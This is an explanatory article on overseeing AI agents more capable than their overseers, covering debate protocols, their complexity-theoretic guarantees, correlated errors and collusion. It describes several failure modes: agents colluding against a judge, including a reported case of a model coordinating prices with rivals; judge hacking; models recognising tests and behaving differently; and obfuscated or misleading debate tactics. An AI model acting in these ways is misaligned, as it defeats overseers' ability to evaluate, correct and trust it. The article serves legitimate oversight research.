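# The limits of overseeing AI agents more capable than their overseers: judging competing claims and detecting collusion

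## What an overseer of more capable agents has to do

AI agents are software systems that carry out long tasks, such as writing a program or running a series of experiments, with little human direction. An overseer is the person or AI system responsible for evaluating that work and acting on the evaluation, by accepting the work, sending it back or changing how the agent behaves in future. Most of the tools for doing this date from a time when the overseer understood the task better than the machine did, which is no longer true for a growing number of tasks. The *capability gap* is how much an agent's ability exceeds its overseer's on a given task.

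*Scalable oversight* is the search for methods that let a weaker overseer reliably supervise a stronger system. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the goal as supervision that stays effective after models reach broadly human-level performance. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) is more specific, requiring a method to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning it assesses. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a UK AI Security Institute study that draws on 25 expert interviews, concludes that existing techniques largely work on today's systems but depend on conditions that are likely to weaken.

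### Checking an answer and producing one

The simplest way to oversee an agent is to check its work directly. The overseer doesn't have to be as good as the agent, because checking work is often easier than producing it. For example, no known method can quickly find a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once in every case, but anyone can verify a proposed trip by tracing it. Computer scientists call the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly P and the class whose solutions it can check quickly NP, and most of them believe the two classes differ. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assume that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They note that judging a bare "yes" or "no" is an exception, because it is about as hard as answering the question, and that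 evaluation becomes easier only when the agent has to explain its answer.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) orders tasks by how much the human can do. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture. For others, such as a robot's backflip, a person cannot perform the task but can recognise when it is done well. For still harder tasks, the person cannot tell good work from bad, because the work is too hard to follow or its flaw is too subtle.

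Direct checking fails in such cases. Leike and colleagues give the examples of machine code, a large corporate network, and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, whose effects take time to appear. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) adds that an agent may act faster than anyone can review. Agents also produce a lot of material, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) observes that even an expert would struggle to judge an autonomous agent's full output directly. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a potential "dependency trap", in which people want AI most where expert judgement is scarce or unreliable, but need that judgement to know whether the AI is reliable there.

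An overseer less capable than the agents it judges makes systematic mistakes as well as random ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used one language model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the key for grading other models. Each grader underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong. It overrated weaker models that shared its mistakes. A grader that reads explanations might do better than one that only compares answers, but the direction of the error is worrying because the better agents lose marks.

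Studying this kind of oversight requires someone who knows the right answer. Bowman and colleagues use a design called *sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers pick a task on which a model does better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts then grade the outcome. The experts supply the *ground truth*, a correct answer that the experimenter knows independently of the judge. Success in such a test can still mislead. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data from Bowman's experiment and suggest that participants may have done well on factual questions partly by answering what they knew and otherwise deferring to the model. That strategy stops helping once the model knows everything the overseer knows.

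### Comparing agents instead

An overseer who cannot tell whether a piece of work is good may still be able to tell which of two agents wins an argument about it. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the board game Go. A novice cannot judge a move proposed by a program far stronger than any human. But a second copy of the program can show a countermove, the first can answer, and the two can continue until the game ends and the novice counts the score.

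Go makes comparing competing claims look somewhat easier than it is, because anybody who can count can use its rules to determine who won. A security audit has no such score, so the dispute must narrow to a point the judge can check. Irving and colleagues treat whether this happens as an empirical question. They base their hope on the claim that in such a contest it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie".

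Comparison rests on two conditions:

- The judge can tell the better claim from the worse.
- The agents do not cooperate against the judge.

An overseer who compares agents' competing claims can be misled because the agents collude or because the overseer judges badly. Even a perceptive judge learns nothing from two agents that have agreed on the same falsehood, and a judge who sides with whichever agent sounds more confident can go wrong even when the agents are sincere rivals. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents whenever both seem honest, but saw that this would make things worse because the agents could then agree on consistent lies. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that their debate experiments assume real opposition, and that advanced agents might instead collaborate to deceive the judge. Researchers disagree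 about whether capable agents would do this.

The two conditions also conflict, because making the agents equally strong can make them less independent. If one agent is much stronger than its opponent, it can tell the judge lies that the opponent cannot refute. Irving and colleagues solve this by making both agents copies of one model. But copies have the same blind spots, and they may also find each other easy to predict. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that systems built on a common base model may reason about one another more easily.

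### The novice and the two experts

Philosophers knew this problem long before AI. In Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman traces it to Plato, who asked whether a layman can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman's own version has a novice facing two experts who disagree, on a subject where the novice has no opinions worth relying on. He calls a statement *esoteric* if the novice has no way to establish its truth and *exoteric* if the novice can. Most of what experts say in support of their conclusions is esoteric. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply, describes two broad ways out: work out the issue for yourself, or assess the reliability of the people testifying. Working out the issue is unpromising, since the experts' training is exactly what the novice lacks, so Goldman looks for evidence about the experts. He lists five kinds:

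- the arguments each expert gives for one view and against the other
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people who assess experts, including formal credentials
- evidence of interests and biases
- past track records

A novice can seldom follow experts' arguments to their conclusion, but may notice that one expert rebuts every point while the other rebuts none. Goldman treats this as an inconclusive sign of greater expertise. Quick, smooth answers are a poorer sign, because coached witnesses give them too. A capability gap weakens this evidence because the overseer can assess less of the argument and a more capable agent can give quick, smooth answers at will. Collusion also weakens it, because an agent that withholds a rebuttal makes its partner look like the better expert.

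Agreement is the evidence that collusion ruins most thoroughly, and Goldman shows why with some probability. Let H be the disputed claim. Hearing expert X endorse H should shift the novice's odds by the ratio

P(X endorses H, if H is true) / P(X endorses H, if H is false).

When expert Y agrees, the novice may multiply by a further ratio:

P(Y endorses H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y endorses H, given that X does and H is false).

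Suppose each expert endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Starting from even odds, X's endorsement raises the novice's confidence to 80%, and an endorsement from an independent Y raises it to about 94%. If Y is a disciple who repeats whatever X believes, Y's endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 1, so confidence stays at 80%. The same is true if Y follows X only some of the time but is just as likely to do so when X is wrong as when X is right. Y's agreement adds evidence only to the extent that Y would have caught X's mistake. Agreement among AI models can add much less evidence than the number of models suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a panel of nine model judges from seven model families and found that it held about two independent votes' worth of information. A capability gap does less harm to counting votes, but it makes it harder to judge how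 independent they are.

Goldman regards credentials as an indirect form of agreement, since certifiers approve people who have mastered what the certifiers themselves believe. Appraisals are therefore open to collusion when the appraisers are also AI agents. They are also unreliable when the agent is more capable than its appraiser, because appraisers can vouch for skill only up to roughly their own level.

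The interests of competing experts are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A novice can see why that matters without knowing any oncology, so a capability gap makes this kind of evidence only slightly less useful. Collusion makes it much less useful, because the two parties hide an interest they share, and a novice who takes them for rivals has the most important fact about them wrong.

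Goldman thinks track records may be the best source of evidence for a novice judging experts. A novice can't check today whether a solar eclipse will occur over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it does. An expert who is repeatedly right about such predictions earns trust on questions the novice cannot check. An overseer of AI can build such a record quickly by setting questions with known answers. A capability gap weakens the record where results never become visible or become visible too late. Colluding agents could also keep good records by competing honestly wherever someone will check and cooperating elsewhere. This is a realistic worry, as UK AISI reports that leading models are increasingly able to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour.

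Goldman calls his conclusion "a cause for neither elation nor gloom". AI debate is more ambitious, since it tries an approach that *No Trespassing!* finds unpromising. If two agents can reduce an esoteric dispute to one exoteric statement, the judge can settle the issue directly instead of guessing how reliable the agents are.

### Collusion, tacit coordination and correlated errors

Agents can fail to contradict one another for different reasons. One is *collusion*, which in oversight research means cooperating against the overseer's interest when the overseer relies on the agents' independence or rivalry. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a case from February 2026 in Vending-Bench, a test in which AI agents run simulated vending businesses. The model Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common price levels to its rivals and later noted to itself that "my pricing coordination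 worked". This would harm customers, who depend on rivalry among sellers much as a judge depends on rivalry among debaters.

*Tacit coordination* requires no messages between agents. Each agent watches what the others do and settles on actions that benefit them all. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of German petrol stations, where margins rose in markets with two or three sellers after sellers adopted pricing algorithms that had no way to communicate with each other.

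*Correlated errors* involve no cooperation of any kind. The agents are alike, so they get the same things wrong. Kim and colleagues found that when two models on one leaderboard both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, where chance would give a third. More accurate pairs agreed more in their errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with rising capability. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out what this costs an overseer who takes agreement as a sign of truth. If two checkers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

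p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose one checker accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both would accept 0.5% of false claims. If their errors overlap completely, both would accept 5%, ten times as many, and the overseer would see no disagreement on any of those claims.

Collusion through messages, tacit coordination and correlated errors look the same to the judge, since in each case a false claim goes unchallenged, but they need different remedies. Cutting off communication may stop collusion that depends on messages, but not tacit coordination or correlated errors. Using models from different developers ought to help with correlated errors, but Gorbett and colleagues found little benefit. With one method of reading the models' internal states, mixing model families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but lowered joint acceptance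 of false claims only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, joint acceptance rose slightly.

### Training by reward from a judge

Developers use a judge's verdicts to train the agent as well as to sort good work from bad. The agent produces answers, and a judge scores them or picks the better of two. Because human time is expensive, developers usually train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those judgements. Reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, then adjusts the agent so that its answers earn higher scores. The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the judges are human, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when the judge is a model.

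A correct answer affects this loop only to the extent that the judge recognises it. An agent can therefore learn to win approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right, which is called *judge hacking*. Leike and colleagues show an early case from Atari video games, in which researchers trained a new agent against a frozen reward model. The agent's score from the reward model rose while its real game score collapsed. The type of error also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that approving a wrong answer teaches the agent that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. A judge that errs occasionally may be good enough for sorting finished work but still work poorly for training, because training pushes the agent towards the cases in which the judge errs.

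### The main methods

In *debate*, two agents each state an answer to a question and then take turns making short statements. A judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and that agent wins while the other loses. In the version Irving and colleagues proposed, neither agent has to defend a falsehood, and both may argue for the same answer.

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single agent argues for one answer and the judge may question it. Experimenters often assign the agent the wrong answer half the time. In *open consultancy*, the agent instead argues for the answer it would itself give. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy, so consultancy resembles how most people use AI.

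A *critic* is an agent whose task is to find faults in another agent's answer. In the form Elasky and colleagues study, the critic may also agree with the answer. They argue that such a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checks its objections.

Leike and colleagues proposed *recursive reward modelling*, in which agents trained on easier tasks help people judge harder ones. For instance, to train an agent that writes novels, the user would first train assistants to summarise the plot and assess the prose, then use their help to score the novel. This is one form of *recursive evaluation*, in which overseers also use AI help to evaluate the assistants they rely on. Leike and colleagues leave open whether small mistakes by the assistants lead to larger ones in the agents they help train.

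In *nested oversight*, a trusted system supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next system in the chain. Engels and colleagues stress that every step has to succeed. If five independent steps each have a 90% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is only about 59%.

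## Proofs about what a limited judge can verify through debate

Irving and colleagues supported their proposal for debate with a theorem as well as the comparison with Go. They replaced the human judge with a simple algorithm and worked out which questions it could settle by judging a debate between two perfect players. This class of questions is almost certainly much larger than the class the algorithm could settle alone or by checking a single agent's answer. Researchers later proved theorems that assume more realistic debaters, and counted how much of the debate the judge has to read.

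### From checking to debating

In the definitions of P and NP, "quickly" means in *polynomial time*, so the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. An algorithm that takes *exponential* time might need twice as many steps for every extra symbol, which is soon more than any computer could run. *PSPACE* is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A computer can reuse memory but not time, so even a small memory allows an exponentially long calculation. Irving and colleagues give as examples perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and a physics simulation that runs for an exponential number of steps but needs to store only the current state.

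PSPACE includes everything in P and NP, and most computer scientists believe it includes much more. If they are wrong and P equals PSPACE, a polynomial-time judge could answer all these questions without a debate. Nobody has ruled this out, or even proved that P and NP differ. In November 2026, however, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of an algebraic counterpart to the claim that P and NP differ. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that researchers had long considered this counterpart a warm-up.

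Irving and colleagues reach PSPACE in steps, giving the judge more help at each step. They model the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm H that reads a question q and anything the agents have said about it, then answers yes or no.

- With no agents, the judge computes H(q). This covers the problems in P.
- With one agent, the judge checks a proposed solution x by computing H(q, x). The answer is yes if some x makes H accept, which covers NP.
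- With two agents who make one statement each, Alice offers x and Bob replies with y. The answer is yes if Alice has an x that survives every possible y.
- If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the debate covers all of PSPACE.

The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which best play in a polynomial-length debate gives the right answer. The proof is short because computer scientists already knew how to rewrite any PSPACE problem as a formula of the form "there is an x₁ such that for every y₁ there is an x₂ such that for every y₂...", ending in something easy to check. Such a formula describes a debate in which Alice chooses each x and Bob chooses each y. Alice can force a win if the formula is true, and Bob can if it is false.

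Irving and colleagues call these arguments "analogies only" and do not expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They take the theorem as evidence that the agents' strength and developers' ability to train them, rather than the judge, could limit debate.

### Splitting a claim until one step is left

Such a debate might be about how many numbers of up to n bits are prime. A computer can quickly test whether one number is prime, but there are 2ⁿ numbers in the range, too many to test one by one. Alice states how many primes are in the whole range and how many are in the lower half, and the judge subtracts to get the count for the upper half. If Alice's total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. Bob says which half is wrong, Alice splits that half in the same way, and they repeat this until one number is left, which the judge tests.

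Suppose Alice claims that there are 19 primes below 64, when there are really 18. The debate might run like this:

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 63 | 19 | 18 |
| 32 to 63 | 8 | 7 |
| 48 to 63 | 4 | 3 |
| 56 to 63 | 3 | 2 |
| 56 to 59 | 2 | 1 |
| 56 to 57 | 1 | 0 |
| 57 only | 1 | 0 |

Alice can choose where to put the extra prime, but she cannot get rid of it, because the two halves have to add up to a number she has already given. She eventually has to say that 57 is prime, and she loses because it is 3 × 19. The judge has done six subtractions and tested one number, without knowing the true counts in the right-hand column. For numbers of up to 1,000 bits, the debate would take 1,000 splits. If Alice tells the truth from the start, Bob cannot win, because every count he disputes will turn out to be right.

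The same method works for a long simulation. Alice gives the final state and the state halfway through, Bob says which half contains the error, and they continue until they disagree about a single step. The debate is short because it follows only one branch of a much larger argument. The judge learns nothing directly about the other branches and has to trust that Bob would have disputed them if they had been worse for Alice.

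Irving and colleagues also imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says that the proof is wrong and that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob answers that the lemma follows from Theorem 14.2 and Definition 17.6. They keep narrowing the dispute until it concerns one logical inference. The judge may not know what a functor is. But if both agents accept that a certain functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique, the judge can see that this functor is unique too. Alice can't reject one of the earlier statements, because by saying that Lemma 23.8 is the first mistake, she accepted everything before it.

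Irving and colleagues reasonably expect readers to feel uneasy about this. A statement can look logical and still contain a hidden flaw, and people may be bad at checking inferences about things they do not understand. The debate might also run to 100 statements when the judge can follow only three at a time. The theorem still holds for a judge who checks only three statements at a time, but Irving and colleagues suspect a person working this way would make more mistakes.

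### Treating human judgement as an oracle

Software can now verify mathematical proofs written in a formal language, so mathematics may be the field that needs human judges least. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* instead uses the example of an AI agent doing quantitative social science, where many decisions have several defensible answers and some standards are unwritten. No algorithm H exists for judging this kind of work, so the theory needs another way to represent the human judge.

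*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) represents human judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions without revealing how it arrives at the answers. Both the debaters and the judge can query it. When a debater queries the oracle in training, the debater predicts what a person would say from what it has learned about people, whereas a real person answers the judge's queries. Only the judge's queries take human time, so the aim of the theorems is to keep these few while letting the debaters do as much work as they need.

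The oracle is also why the method needs two debaters. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that one untrusted agent, without a rival, can convince a polynomial-time judge of the right answer to any PSPACE problem, as long as the judge can ask it random questions. But his proof turns the problem into polynomial equations and checks them at random points, and nobody can turn a person's opinion of a contract into such equations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the single-agent theorem fails once the problem includes an arbitrary oracle. The debate theorem still holds, because the judge can ask the oracle the last disputed question.

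### Doubly-efficient debate

The 2018 theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half Alice has miscounted. For 1,000-bit numbers, working that out would take him roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ steps with the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite. The theorem shows that an honest debater could win, but that is little help if no computer could carry out the winning strategy.

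Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest debater to win with a polynomial amount of work, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge has to do much less work than either of them, which is why they call this *doubly-efficient debate*. For a yes-or-no question on which Alice argues for yes, a protocol has to meet two conditions, with c above one half and s below it:

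- If the right answer is yes, an honest Alice makes the judge say yes with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
- If the right answer is no, an honest Bob keeps the probability that the judge says yes to s or less, whatever Alice does.

This turns the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie into a claim that can be proved. Brown-Cohen and colleagues begin with the case where the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. Suppose the full reasoning takes T steps. In one protocol, Alice states what the situation should be halfway through, Bob says which half is wrong, and they repeat this on that half. This takes about log₂ T rounds, or about 20 for a million steps. In a simpler protocol, Alice writes out all T steps, Bob points to one that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Each honest debater does only slightly more work than going through the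 reasoning once, and the number of questions put to a person does not grow with T.

The simpler protocol uses *cross-examination*, in which the judge or a debater can question separate copies of an agent, and no copy can see the others' answers. Developers can get the same effect by removing earlier messages from what the model sees, if the copies have no other way to communicate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the appeal of doubly-efficient debate with a model that drafts legal contracts. Every passage matters, since misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, but paying experts to read thousands of full drafts during training would be far too expensive. In the debate, Alice justifies the contract passage by passage, Bob picks one place, and a person reads a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract is. Once the model is in use, the debate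 can run without a person, and users trust Alice's output unless Bob objects.

The simple oracle does not account for disagreement between people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the model to an oracle that answers yes with some probability, and illustrate it with a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and estimates a 75% chance that a human rater would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the judge asks a number of raters. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins.

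A dishonest debater can also exploit randomness. In the original halving debate, Alice could misrepresent a random process by choosing the outcomes of its random steps herself, so that every step looked plausible although the final result was extremely unlikely. Irving and colleagues had no general solution to this. In the 2023 protocol, Alice and Bob are each supposed to supply a random number between 0 and 1, and the part of their sum after the decimal point determines the outcome of the step. Neither can control that outcome as long as one of them chooses at random and the other cannot see the choice in advance.

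The number of human judgements needed grows with K², where K measures how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in people's opinions. If the chance of a yes from the oracle shifts by at most one percentage point on every question, the chance that the whole procedure ends in yes must shift by less than K points. If K does not grow with the length of the reasoning, neither does the number of judgements. This is all that "constant" means in these theorems, and the number can still be large. With the constants in the published protocol and K = 1, the judge would have to collect about 20 million ratings of the one disputed step, because the share of raters who say yes has to be known to within a fraction of a percentage point. A practical version could probably manage with far fewer. The theorem is secure, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalised a version of it in Lean, a language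 in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

These results cover problems whose solutions people could verify if they had time to read the whole argument. Alice may find the solution by any method, but she must be able to write a justification of polynomial length that careful readers would accept. The theorems don't cover answers that are right for reasons no person could follow, even with great patience. Giving both debaters unlimited power would let debate handle such answers, but it would also let a dishonest debater make *obfuscated arguments*, whose flaws an honest debater with realistic computing power cannot find.

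*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* deals with claims that rest on many pieces of evidence. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims, and Bob either disputes one of them or objects that her case is too fragile. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 papers on the subject support it. If Alice says that 66 of them do when most do not, she must have misreported at least 17 of those 66, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of catching her by checking one of them at random. If she says instead that exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single misreported paper could overturn the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The rules let Bob win by pointing out that her case is this fragile.

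Sub-claims can have sub-claims of their own, and each extra level multiplies the number of times the debate has to run for Bob to catch a lie. With three levels like the one in the first example, he catches a lie in only one run out of 64. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that no protocol can do substantially better on such a problem if it treats human judgement purely as a black box.

### How much of the debate the judge has to read

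In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how little of a debate a judge can read and still get the right answer. They define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect, across the question and the debaters' statements, to decide correctly in every case, with no limit on how much the debaters write.

Their most concrete result concerns circuits. A circuit is a network of simple logic gates, each of which takes two bits and outputs one, and its size s is the number of gates. If a circuit of size s computes the answer, the judge needs to inspect at most

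log₂(s) + 3 bits.

Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her calculation or names a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs, and naming one gate out of s takes log₂(s) bits. The judge reads Bob's choice, then reads the three bits Alice wrote for that gate's output and two inputs. Everyone knows how the circuit is built, so the judge can check whether that output is correct. Bob can also point to the final gate to show that Alice's calculation contradicts her answer.

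For a circuit with s = 2⁴⁰ gates (about 1.1 trillion), Alice's statement is about 137 gigabytes long. The judge reads 43 bits of information, 40 to find out where to look and three once there. Doubling the number of gates would add only one bit to what the judge reads. The debaters still have to do the whole calculation, since Alice has to work out a trillion values and Bob has to find the wrong one.

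Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that the problems a judge can decide by inspecting a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input size are exactly those in *PSPACE/poly*. This class extends PSPACE by giving the computer a polynomial amount of advice that depends only on the input's length.

In one direction, any problem in PSPACE/poly has a debate that a polynomial-size circuit can judge. Alice can therefore write out the circuit's calculation, Bob can point to a mistake in it, and the real judge needs to check only one gate. Because the circuit's size is polynomial in n, the judge reads at most a constant times log n bits. In the other direction, a judge who reads only a · log₂(n) bits can consult at most about nᵃ different places, even if each answer affects where the judge looks next. The debate can then drop every statement the judge would never read, which leaves it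 polynomial in length, and a polynomial-size table, which serves as the advice, can replace the judge.

No protocol could do much better. If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit input, the judge has to inspect at least log₂(n) bits, and allowing a randomised judge to be wrong up to a third of the time lowers this by at most three bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention that a million-bit input would take "only around 20 queries", but 20 is this minimum, and the theorem guarantees only that some constant multiple of it is enough. If checking the original debate took a circuit of n³ gates, for example, the bound for a million-bit input would be 63 bits, which is still a tiny part of the input.

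The number of bits is a rough measure of human effort. Forty of the 43 bits in the example are an address, which a computer could look up for the judge, and checking one logic gate is trivial, but a single step in an argument about a contract might take a lawyer an hour. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give the debaters unlimited computing power, and leave open whether so few bits would be enough when the debaters have realistic limits or the judge has to consult human opinion.

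### What the theorems assume

All of these results require that the debaters have opposed interests and play as well as possible, and that the judge is right about the final small step.

A judge can decide after reading 43 bits out of a trillion only because Bob gains by exposing any error in the rest. If Bob would rather keep quiet, nobody has checked Alice's calculation at all. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) say in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate requires agents with proper incentives to argue, equal ability and one side that tells the truth. They find the need for a truthful side particularly worrying, and show that a judge can sometimes do without it by questioning a single agent. Their main method works when the result is *robust*, meaning that changing a small fraction of the oracle's answers would not change it. An agent that wants to prove a false result then has to misstate more than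 that fraction of the answers, so the judge can catch it by checking a random sample. The method does not work when the result depends on every answer being right, because the judge then has to check them all.

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, make this more efficient by using the judge's control over the computer that runs the agent. The judge saves the agent's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks a different question. The agent cannot adapt its answer to questions it no longer remembers. In a test on circuits with up to 2²⁶ (about 67 million) oracle gates, the judge made a median of about 76 queries. The guarantee fails if the agent can store notes somewhere the judge does not rewind.

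Best play is a demanding assumption because a winning honest strategy can exist without training ever finding it. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that real agents will only approximate best play, and that nobody has shown that nearly optimal debaters are nearly honest. They also worry about cycles in which both agents learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to an agent that starts lying again. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. Among other claims, the developer would have to defend the claim that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could do much better by changing strategy. The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* should make this somewhat easier because an honest debater can follow the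 same strategy against every opponent. In the protocol it improves on, the winning reply depends on what the opponent does.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that earlier theorems assume the debaters know the judge's standards. In training, the debaters have to learn these standards one verdict at a time. Lechner and colleagues construct cases in which rival debaters never learn to give the right answers, although debaters who work together to find the truth would learn after a fixed number of mistakes. The opposed interests that the earlier theorems need to keep debaters honest can therefore prevent the debaters from learning what an honest answer is.

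The last assumption is easy to miss in the mathematics, because nobody doubts the judge when the final step is a logic gate or a test of whether 57 is prime. But when a person has to judge that step, the theorems on doubly-efficient debate define the right answer as whatever follows from people's judgements. If people consistently misjudge a certain kind of step, a perfect debate will reproduce their mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what debate can verify when the oracle is wrong about some questions, and Lechner and colleagues prove that a few wrong verdicts in training can lead to many times as many wrong answers.

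## Where the proofs stop applying: uncheckable arguments and mistaken judges

The original theorem of Irving and colleagues assumes that Bob can find any mistake in Alice's argument and that the judge gets the last small step right. If either assumption fails, a dishonest Alice can win by building an argument whose flaw Bob can't find, or by putting the flaw where she expects the judge to miss it.

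### Debates between people about physics

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe experiments at OpenAI in which people took the place of the AI agents. Two debaters who knew physics argued over a puzzle in front of a judge who did not. In one puzzle, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside it floated in water, and the question was whether the water level would rise, fall or stay the same when the ice melted. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a wrong answer by any means that worked. To get judges who were careful but knew little physics, the researchers accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

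Barnes told Filan (2021) that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this. The team played to win, looked for ways the dishonest side could succeed, and changed the rules to block those tactics. They reported tactics that worked rather than win rates, so the results show what can go wrong but not how often.

When the debaters could write whatever they liked, the dishonest one often did well by moving the argument onto confusing ground. In the ice puzzle, for example, "the iceberg" might mean the ice alone or the ice with the air inside it, and a debater could switch between these meanings depending on which part of the argument was under attack. The team found a rule to counter each of several such tactics:

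| Dishonest tactic | New rule |
|---|---|
| Dodging questions and changing the subject | Debaters list explicit claims, and the debate continues on one disputed claim |
| Making true claims that add up to a misleading picture | The opponent can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Using a vague term and choosing its meaning later | The opponent can question a teammate who has not seen the later part of the debate |
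| Returning to the same question so that the debate never ends | A debater pays points to choose the next claim |
| Overstating a probability | Points depend on the accuracy of the stated probability |

The last rule matters because a judge who picks whichever answer came closer to what happened can reward exaggeration. Suppose an event has a 98% chance of happening, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. The dishonest debater then wins 98% of the time. A scoring rule that heavily penalises confident mistakes gives the honest answer a better score on average.

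### Obfuscated arguments

One tactic, the *obfuscated argument*, still worked under all these rules. Both debaters know its conclusion is wrong, but only a few of its many steps are bad, and neither debater can efficiently find them.

Suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime. It is the product of two large primes, and a quick test shows both debaters that it isn't prime. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and there is no known fast method of finding them. Alice divides the possible values of the smaller factor into four ranges, each equally likely to contain it. She then claims that each range contains no factor, and exactly one of these four claims is false.

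In the debate about the number of primes below 64, Bob won because he knew the true count for every range. Here he can only guess, with a one in four chance of disputing the false claim. If he guesses wrong, the debate moves to a range that contains no factor, and Alice can tell the truth from then on. If he guesses right, she splits that range into four and he has to guess again. After five rounds, the chance that he has picked the false claim every time is 1 in 1,024. The debate would need about 500 rounds to reach a single number that the judge could test.

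Bob can tell the judge that Alice's argument must contain a flaw somewhere, but a dishonest Bob can say the same about a long argument that is correct. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater calls sound and the other calls flawed. Checking a step rarely helps the judge tell the cases apart, because almost every step in the dishonest argument is correct too. A judge who accepts every argument in which nobody finds a flaw will accept obfuscated arguments, and one who rejects arguments on the suspicion of a flaw will reject long honest ones.

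Barnes and Christiano do not expect the prime-number example to fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than running the quick test. They also give a method from formal logic that leaves no such clue. To defend a false statement F, Alice picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both "A" and "A implies F". If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, because in logic a false statement implies anything. So exactly one claim is false, and finding it means working out whether A is true. Alice can split each claim in the same way, and ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

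In the physics debates, the dishonest debater did something similar with claims that an honest debater could plausibly make. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. They did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws, so some of these arguments may be weaker than they look. Honest arguments were often long too. In one case, about 30 steps covered less than half of the honest argument, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater.

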